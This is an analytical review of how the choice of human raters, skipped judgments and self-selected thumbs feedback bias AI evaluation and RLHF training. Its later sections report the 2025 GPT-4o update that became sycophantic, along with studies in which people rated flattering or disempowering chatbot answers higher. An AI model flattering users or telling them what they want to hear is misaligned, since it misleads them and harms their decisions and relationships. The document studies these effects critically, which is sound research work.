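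Samples balanced by age, ethnicity and politics have a similar limitation. In the Prolific study by Petrova and colleagues, the order of models differed between age groups. Everyone used the same website and voting form, which makes it more plausible that the raters themselves differed. But participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked about things that suited different models. Weighting the votes to match the census corrects the mix of people, but it can't show whether the raters or their topics caused the difference.

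In the medical study by Afolabi and colleagues, physicians separated the models more clearly than lay raters did. Both groups judged the same answers, so differences in prompts can't explain this. Physicians' expertise may explain it, but so may the fact that the two groups rated different qualities.

A better-controlled comparison would have clinicians, scientists and a balanced sample of the public vote on the same stored pairs of answers, using Arena's four buttons. Any difference in model rankings would then come from the raters. Comparing these groups' votes with the prompt writers' votes would also show whether people vote differently when judging answers to their own questions, as Arena's voters do.

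Arena once let people on its Discord server vote on AI-generated videos that other users had requested. It also published a separate ranking based only on votes from the prompts' authors. Since March 2026, only the author of a prompt has been able to vote on the result. The older votes could still show how often authors and other voters disagreed about the same two videos.

The preferences of Arena's voters now also affect rankings in which nobody votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company introduced automatic evaluations in July 2026 that use reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These evaluations can rank a new model without waiting for votes, but the data behind them comes from people who chose to vote and includes no direct information about those who left.

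## The rating pools used to train models

In the best-documented RLHF projects, developers paid people to compare answers, so the developers decided who rated and what the raters saw. Arena instead trains its reward models on votes from volunteers, and developers can also treat users' clicks as a reward. Rater selection has a more direct effect in training than in evaluation, because a biased reward model changes how the model behaves, not just how good it appears to be.

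Much of what is publicly known about these pools comes from three older projects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used comparisons of written answers to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) did the same for a chatbot at Anthropic.

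### Hiring and screening

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and mostly chose candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The researchers couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they also asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text for.

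A test like this removes careless people, but it also favours people who share the researchers' standards. Suppose half the candidates share those standards and match the researchers on 80% of comparisons, while the other half are just as careful but have different standards and match on 70%. With a strict pass mark of 75 out of 100 comparisons, about 91% of the like-minded candidates would pass but only 16% of the others, so like-minded raters would make up 85% of the pool.

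OpenAI's test doesn't appear to have produced an unusually uniform pool. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same companies, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have rated different answers, so this doesn't prove that screening lowered agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria.

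Bai and colleagues screened raters by their writing instead. They invited experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk to chat with their models, then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, expecting that such people would also judge answers well. They didn't screen for agreement, and later found that the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because each of the 20 supplied about 4% of the data on average, a taste shared by five of them would affect about a fifth of all comparisons.

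The pools at the two companies looked very different:

| | OpenAI contractors (19 answered) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, selected workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT come from a voluntary survey that about half the contractors didn't answer. Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35. Depending on the ages of the other 21 or so, the share of the whole team under 35 could be anywhere from 35% to 88%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, also used an optional survey and found that its raters were more likely to be White and American. Among the InstructGPT respondents, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

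*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers publish about their training data, found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. The survey also presents uncertain figures as facts. It repeats the percentages from the 19 respondents as if they described all 40 contractors, and it treats the 53% who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian as people based in Southeast Asia. To estimate a selection effect, outsiders would need to know at least how many people rated, how the developer chose them and how often they skipped items.

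### Choosing items and dropping judgments

Developers also select what the raters judge. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They wanted to collect the most informative comparisons, but the method made performance worse in some tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reported that it did no better than choosing clips at random.

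Most prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, with a limit of 200 per customer. Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages, so the choice of raters also determined the topics, as it does on Chatbot Arena.

The projects handled ties and abstentions differently. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They counted an equal pair as half a win for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. They also encouraged raters to rank similar answers as tied, but dropped those ties before training the reward model. As in the Arena example, dropping ties widens the winner's lead, so the reward model learns a stronger preference than the raters have.

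Bai and colleagues had raters indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, and discarded the weakest preferences. They instructed selected workers to click near the middle when two answers were equally good or bad, especially when both had serious problems. Discarding weak preferences therefore probably removed many pairs of poor answers, which would have given the reward model less training data on which of two bad answers is worse.

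Instructions can change ratings even when the raters stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% on which they preferred overall. People who agree on both qualities can still disagree overall if they weigh the two differently.

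Raters can also reward something the developer doesn't want. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

### How skipping can reverse a learned preference

Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group in which 60% prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% belong to a group in which only 20% do. Overall support for A is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%, so B is the majority's choice. Now suppose that the smaller group skips half its comparisons, perhaps because the topic is upsetting, and that the skips are random within the group. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the evaluator would record these votes:

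| | Comparisons shown | Skipped | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 700 | 0 | 420 | 280 |
| Smaller group | 300 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 450 | 400 |

A now has 52.9% of the votes. The majority flips as soon as the smaller group skips more than about 22% of its comparisons.

A shift of five points looks minor, but training can magnify it. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula sets the difference between two answers' rewards to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. With all 1,000 votes, A's reward minus B's is ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08. With the skipped votes missing, it is ln(450/400) = +0.12. In Ouyang and colleagues' method, training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training reached the exact maximum, the new odds of producing A instead of B would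 be

new odds = original odds × e^(reward difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the original model produced each answer half the time, the trained model would produce A 1.8% of the time with all the votes and 99.7% of the time without the skipped ones. Real training stops short of this maximum, and a reward model learns from many prompts at once, so the shift in practice would be smaller. But a model trained to seek the higher reward has no reason to reproduce a 48–52 split.

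Skipping, like survey nonresponse, causes bias only when it is linked to preference. If both groups skip half their comparisons, or everyone skips most tax law questions because they are tedious, the reward model just has less data.

Having few comparisons on a type of question can still do harm. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error around an even split is about 3 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 10. Training steers a model toward answers with a high predicted reward, so it can reinforce answers that the reward model overrates.

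Bai and colleagues looked for this problem by splitting their data in half and training a separate reward model on each part. They then trained a chatbot with one reward model and scored it with both. The scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave clearly higher scores. This check can detect errors due to limited data, but not bias from skipping, because a random split leaves the same opinions missing from both halves and both reward models would be biased in the same way.

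### Different participants, different favourite models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew on a much broader pool of raters than the early RLHF projects. Its 1,500 participants, recruited through Prolific, were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to match the British and American censuses. But everyone spoke English, and the pool as a whole still leaned White, Western and educated.

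Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see.

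Model rankings depended on where participants lived or came from. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among Americans, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, because random samples of 100 participants were too small to separate the top ten models clearly. Topic also affected the rankings. The model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the reverse. Topics differed somewhat by region, so regional gaps in the rankings may not come from different tastes.

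Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew between 10 and 100 people from the representative American sample, picked the model with the group's highest average rating, and checked how much the wider population liked it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100.

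Groups of 100 white people tended to choose models that the whole population rated higher than the models chosen by representative groups, but these choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only the overall average would have concluded that the all-white pool was better.

The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the models that answered the opening message. With four models, random choice would give 25%. A larger or better balanced pool can show which model has the broadest appeal, but most people may still have a different favourite. The simulation chose between finished models, so it can't show how much a model would change if a different group supplied its training data.

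### Ratings without a preference behind them

The comparisons so far assume that a rating expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and apply Converse's idea of non-attitudes to RLHF. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

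Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent pairs in which the exchanges were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences made up on the spot, four to be signs of confusion or inattention, and one to be a real but unsettled opinion. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of cases already known to be inconsistent, not 57% of all PRISM ratings. Some of the 44 inconsistencies may also be reasonable, because PRISM participants usually rated an answer next to others, and the same greeting may deserve a lower score beside three better ones.

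The paper's claim that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar prompts is much weaker. It seems to come from a count of 43,933 pairs that matched on the prompt but not necessarily on the answer. Because up to four models answered each opening message, PRISM contains tens of thousands of pairs in which one person rated different answers to the same prompt, and the ratings were meant to distinguish between those answers.

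Evidence from PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, avoids this problem but is narrow. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, as judged by a single researcher. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

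### Whether filtering removes noise or people

To study the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided

the variance of a rater's scores within a theme

by

the variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than raters above it. The paper's abstract describes this as a shift of over 13 points caused by filtering, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves of the pool. Removing the more inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half that gap.

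Ghafouri and colleagues also state in their abstract that filtering flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this claim, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from the whole pool, drawing only from the more consistent raters changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent raters changed 11. If the published figure is the sum of these (28 out of 150 would be 18.7%), then removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of labels, which is still enough to matter for a safety filter.

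The ratio is a doubtful basis for removing raters, because it doesn't test whether they would repeat their answers. Suppose one rater scores minor privacy questions at 10 and serious ones at 90, and does the same for questions about weapons. This rater's ratio is about 1, which looks inconsistent even if every score would be the same a week later. Another rater who gives every privacy question 40 and every weapons question 90 has a ratio of 0, despite ignoring how serious each request is. Filtering by the ratio could therefore remove the people who read the prompts most carefully.

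Filtering out inconsistent raters could also remove people who sincerely hold a more tolerant view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group. But more inconsistent raters tended to give lower average harm scores (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter would exclude many of the most permissive raters.

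Random clicking could explain some of that correlation, because random scores average about 50 and would lower any mean above that, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the consistent raters averaged 70, for example, the others would have to click at random about two-thirds of the time to score 13 points lower. Comparing the groups separately on mild and serious prompts would help distinguish random clicking from tolerance. Random clickers should score mild prompts higher than other raters do and serious prompts lower, whereas tolerant raters should score both lower.

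Repeated items are a fairer test of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate this would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, enough to catch someone who answers at random but too few to make fine distinctions between raters. If a rater is truly consistent on 80% of items, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 18 percentage points, so a strict cut-off would remove many reliable raters by chance.

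Instead of removing raters, developers can allow for noise when fitting the reward model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of choosing the better clip can never exceed 95%. A fixed rate can't reflect that ratings of a greeting may be more arbitrary than ratings of a medical answer. More elaborate models can give each rater and each item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that a missing opinion, a confusing question and an unsettled opinion need different remedies. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce better reward models.

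### Training on different rater groups

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of whether a reward model learns the habits of its raters. They divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the excluded group. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by about the same margin as raters who had. These results are good evidence that the models don't depend on a few raters' quirks. But all the raters came from the same two companies, so the tests don't measure how well the reward model would predict the preferences of a different population.

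Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five responses to prompts about gender. Men judged the responses 18% less toxic than women did (probably a difference in odds, not in points on the scale). Black participants judged the responses more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives judged them more emotionally aware than liberals did.

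Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

| Raters compared | Quality measured | Advantage for the group named first |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Low toxicity | 3.4 points |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
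| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |

These differences suggest that the choice of raters can change both the data and the behaviour of a model trained on it. The groups that were more critical of the original responses produced the larger improvements, as would be expected if training passed their standards on to the model.

However, the groups also rated partly different responses. There were 1,761 responses with an average of 3.1 raters each, so many of the responses that women rated had few or no ratings from men. Some of the 3.4-point gap may come from which responses each group happened to rate. Training seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven learned from the same ratings. A useful control would be to train models on two random halves of the women's ratings and see how far the resulting models differ. Opinions also varied widely within groups. For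 toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure with the same reference points as kappa, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

The models in this experiment were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompts covered one subject. Commercial developers combine ratings with written rules and other training data, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of the rater pool. The evidence that rater selection changes ratings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes finished chatbots. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect of skipping.

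Developers can't safely fill the gaps in a rating pool by having language models imitate the missing people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this on three English rating tasks. Telling the models which group to imitate moved their ratings closer to those of the groups they already matched best and further from those of the other groups.

### Modelling disagreement instead of averaging it

Some researchers argue that a reward model should represent disagreement instead of reducing it to one number. Such a model could predict each group's preference separately, or predict the spread of ratings, which would preserve the kind of disagreement among the psychiatrists that averaging hid.

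Predicting each group's preferences separately could also correct the skipped-comparison example. The smaller group's remaining votes are 30 for A and 120 for B, so the reward model would still learn that 20% of its members prefer A. Weighting the two groups' predictions by 70% and 30% restores the overall figure of 48%. Like any weighting, this works only if the developer knows each rater's group and, within each group, skipping is unrelated to preference. The groups that matter may also not be demographic ones, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics add little to predictions about new raters.

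Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement and found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes. They interpret this as a benefit of preserving disagreement, but it could also come from having more data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity judgments, while a majority vote leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 responses. Training on 1,761 individual ratings, chosen at random across the same responses, would help separate the two explanations.

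Ghafouri and colleagues object that a model of disagreement may treat arbitrary ratings as a minority opinion. If 20% of raters choose at random between two answers, the reward model could learn that a tenth of people prefer an answer that nobody likes. Repeating items can reduce this risk, since a sincere minority should mostly make the same choices again. Developers could then model the disagreement that persists, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each opinion when a chatbot can give only one answer.

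## Thumbs feedback from ChatGPT users

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below each answer, but they don't have to. Those who click are self-selected, like Chatbot Arena's voters and unlike most paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

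Most public information about the episode comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-deployment test that tracked it. OpenAI gave the users' favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the model.

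OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI's account establishes

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

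The A/B test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it measured thumbs clicks along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-up clicks, a higher thumbs-up rate in the test may only show that the training worked. OpenAI didn't report the result for each measure.

It also did not report who clicks, which leaves at least two possible explanations for why the clicks favoured agreeable answers. The people who click may be an unrepresentative minority who like flattery more than other users do. If so, ratings from a representative sample would fix the problem. Or users in general may like flattery. The clicks would then have recorded a common preference fairly accurately, and ratings from a representative sample would train an equally sycophantic model.

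When users give feedback may matter too. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user might enjoy a flattering answer at first but regret following it days later.

The most direct way to separate the first two explanations would be to ask a random sample of users to rate answers that other users had already rated with a thumbs up or down. If the sample favoured the flattering answers as strongly as the clickers did, the preference would be general. OpenAI could also use its existing records to compare people who click often with people who have clicked once. If only the frequent clickers favoured flattery, that would support the minority explanation, although this comparison would not cover people who never click.

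### How few people click

OpenAI hasn't said how often ChatGPT users click the thumbs buttons, but *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports figures for a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. In nine weeks of records from 372 developers, about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%) had thumbs ratings. Each conversation belonged to one developer, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers, or roughly a third, ever clicked.

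The sample included only developers who had made more than 10 requests, so these rates don't cover people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up. ChatGPT's rates may also differ, since a programmer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and rate an answer.

The best available evidence on which ChatGPT users give thumbs feedback is a survey of 526 users from May 2023, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs feedback, but the link was weak (Cramér's V of 0.166, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, and this link was about as weak. The survey therefore suggests that thumbs feedback appeals more to frequent users, and written comments to people with technical experience.

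About a third of the 78 respondents who hadn't used any of the feedback features said this was because they didn't know they could.

Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for AI enthusiasts and Prolific, where they screened people by whether they had used chatbots and submitted feedback. As a result, 76% of respondents had given thumbs feedback, and just over half of those claimed to do so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Such frequent feedback is hard to reconcile with users rating only 0.6% of turns, even though that figure comes from a different product and a session can have many turns. The respondents were probably unusually keen to give feedback, or they overestimated how often they did.

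### When thumbs-up rates can be compared

Satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 users are satisfied. If 0.5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 2% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, each group produces 400 clicks, and the thumbs-up rate is 50% even though 80% of users are satisfied.

The correlation between satisfaction and clicking in this example is only about −0.07. But so few people click that, by Meng's formula, the thumbs-up rate is about as accurate as asking two random users whether they were satisfied.

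A company may not mind a misleading rate if it only wants to know which of two models is better. The general rule is

thumbs-up clicks / thumbs-down clicks = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

The last term is 0.5/2, or 0.25, in the example. If it is the same for both models, the one with more satisfied users also gets the higher thumbs-up rate. If it differs, the order can reverse:

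| Model | Satisfied users | Click rate if satisfied | Click rate if dissatisfied | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 69% |
| C | 90% | 1% | 4% | 69% |
| D | 75% | 1% | 2% | 60% |

Model B correctly ranks above model A, although the gap grows from 10 points to 19. Model C's users click twice as often as model B's, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the ratio is still 0.25. Model D satisfies fewer people than model A but gets a higher thumbs-up rate, because its satisfied users are more willing to click. This could happen if model D flatters people, since people who have just been complimented may want to return the compliment. A click rate of just over 0.67% among model D's satisfied users would put it ahead of model A.

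The ratio can also change even if everyone clicks as often as before. Suppose a fifth of users are enthusiasts who click five times as often as everyone else, whether they are satisfied or not. The old model satisfies 80% of both groups. A more flattering model satisfies 90% of the enthusiasts but only 76% of the others, so overall satisfaction drops from 80% to 79%. The thumbs-up rate rises from 80% to 84%, because more of the satisfied users now belong to the group that clicks often. The minority explanation could have worked this way at OpenAI. If the flattering model had pleased both groups equally, satisfaction and the thumbs-up rate would have risen together.

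### Experiments in which everyone rates

Experiments can remove the effect of who chooses to click by asking every participant for a rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The 2026 journal version added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. A random half got a sycophantic model, which took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that wasn't sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality, or nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. They also trusted that model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments,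 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply, which they rated up to 15% higher when it was sycophantic.

The higher ratings didn't mean better advice. After talking to the sycophantic model, people were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who got sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who got non-sycophantic replies.

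These results support the second explanation. None of the traits Cheng and colleagues tested, including how much people used AI, significantly changed how much more people liked the sycophantic answers. If frequent users like flattery no more than other people, their extra clicks can't explain why the thumbs data favoured it. But detecting a difference between groups takes many more participants than detecting an overall effect, so the experiments may have missed modest differences. They also didn't test whether people who press feedback buttons in everyday use like flattery more than people who don't.

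The experiments may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. They left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval, so every reply either endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done. Some of the 9% could therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The difference matters little for training, since either preference would reward a model for agreeing. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect blunter or gentler advice.

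It is also unclear whether people knew they were rewarding flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may not have noticed the flattery, much as crowd workers seem to miss translation errors. Each person saw only one kind of answer. Showing people both kinds of answer to their own question would make the flattery easier to spot. If they still preferred the flattering answer, that would be better evidence that they like flattery.

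### Approval of disempowering conversations

Anthropic studied thumbs feedback on its own chatbot, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users, where the AI might lead someone to a false belief, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. A language model classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

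Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average rated conversation. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, the rate was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or moral verdicts and seemed to regret it. It was above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

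People who had sent a message drafted by the AI sometimes returned to the same conversation to complain that it hadn't sounded like them. This is some evidence that it matters when people give a rating, since they might have rated the draft positively before sending it. These cases don't include anyone who regretted the message but didn't return to the conversation.

These data include only users who clicked, so they can't separate the minority explanation from the general one. The higher thumbs-up rate could mean that more users were satisfied, or only that satisfied users were more likely to click after an intimate conversation than after getting help with a spreadsheet. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so topic alone doesn't explain it. They note that each rating applied to a whole conversation and that they couldn't test how the same user would have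 rated a less disempowering answer.

People who give thumbs feedback also seem to have unusual conversations. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found no case of a user visibly adopting a moral judgment that wasn't their own. They did find such cases in the feedback data, although that sample was a third as large. The feedback data covered a year, which may explain part of the difference.

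Selection also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose during the year, possibly because Claude made fewer basic mistakes and users had fewer errors to complain about. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowering potential and 400 are complaints about errors. If better models lead to 300 fewer complaints, the share with disempowering potential rises from 3% to 4.3%, although there are still only 30 such conversations.

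Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and choosing by its scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the other changes weakened that signal. However, the prompts were artificial, and the reward model could still favour agreement on other prompts.

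### Users who leave

People who stop using a chatbot can't rate its answers. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied this kind of selection at Apple, using records from a smartphone voice assistant. They took one request from each of about 14,000 users and had people judge whether the response was helpful. Users who got an unhelpful response were less likely to use the assistant again over the next few days. The gap was widest after about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer significant after a week.

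Xiu and colleagues then calculated how this could bias a satisfaction survey. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that the dissatisfied ones are 30 percentage points less likely to return in the next period. If returning former users offset all other departures, about 600 satisfied users and 400 × 0.7 = 280 dissatisfied ones remain. A survey of active users would then show 600/880, or 68%, satisfied, when the true figure is 60%.

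The 30-point gap is an assumption, and it is far larger than the 3.2-point effect they measured for one bad response. With a gap of 3.2 points, the survey would find 60.8%. The true gap could be larger than that, because a dissatisfied user may have had many bad responses. Nam and colleagues also found that Google developers whose messages to the assistant were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use it in the next, though the correlation was weak (0.15).

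The thumbs-up rate rises when dissatisfied users leave and falls because they click more readily than satisfied users, and these two biases don't reliably cancel out. With the click rates from the earlier example, 60% satisfaction would produce a thumbs-up rate of 27%. Once the 120 dissatisfied users had left, the rate would rise to 35%, and the company might think its assistant had improved. An A/B test can avoid this error by tracking everyone assigned to each model, including people who stop using it.

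People who stay may also learn to avoid the assistant's weaknesses. New users of Apple's assistant phrased their requests in more varied and unusual ways than existing users, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests. Over six months the new users' wording became more like existing users', partly because people with unusual requests left and partly because the rest adapted. Success rates can therefore rise even if the assistant gets no better at what people originally wanted from it.

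### Asking a random sample

A company could choose conversations at random and ask those users for a rating. Many would dismiss the request, but the company could calculate the response rate and follow up with a random subset of the nonrespondents.

Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from a fuller list of users than those active in a given period. This would include people who have left, although they are probably the least likely to reply. After the failed update, OpenAI said it might let interested users try some models before launch and comment on them. These volunteers could catch problems early, but they would probably be even keener than the users who click thumbs up or down.

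A random sample wouldn't correct for a general liking for flattery. Asking some users immediately and others a week later would help, because the later group would have had time to find out whether the advice worked.

### Inferring satisfaction from the conversation

Researchers can also estimate satisfaction from users' next messages, which requires no clicks. Nam and colleagues had a language model label each developer's message as positive, negative or neutral about the previous answer. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, so this method found opinions in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did.

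This method can't judge the last answer in a conversation, and it excluded a third of the conversations because the developer had sent only one message. Presumably some of those developers had got what they needed and others had given up. Negative messages also outnumber positive ones partly because people need to write again only when an answer is wrong.

The labels also contain errors. They matched the researchers' own in 75% of the messages checked. Turns labeled neutral outnumbered the others by about nine to one, so if a tenth of them expressed an opinion, the method would have missed nearly as many opinions as it found.

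A high accuracy figure can hide such errors. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that GPT-4 recognised signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but only about 73% of the signs it reported were real, and it found only about 73% of the real ones. These figures imply that signs of satisfaction appeared in roughly 15% of cases, so a program that never detected any would have been about 85% accurate.

How accurately satisfaction can be inferred from users' messages also depends on whether they volunteer their opinions. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a program identified satisfaction with about 95% accuracy when given the user's next message, compared with 75% when given only the conversation up to the chatbot's reply. Those users had to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. The next message helped much less with ordinary users, who didn't have to.

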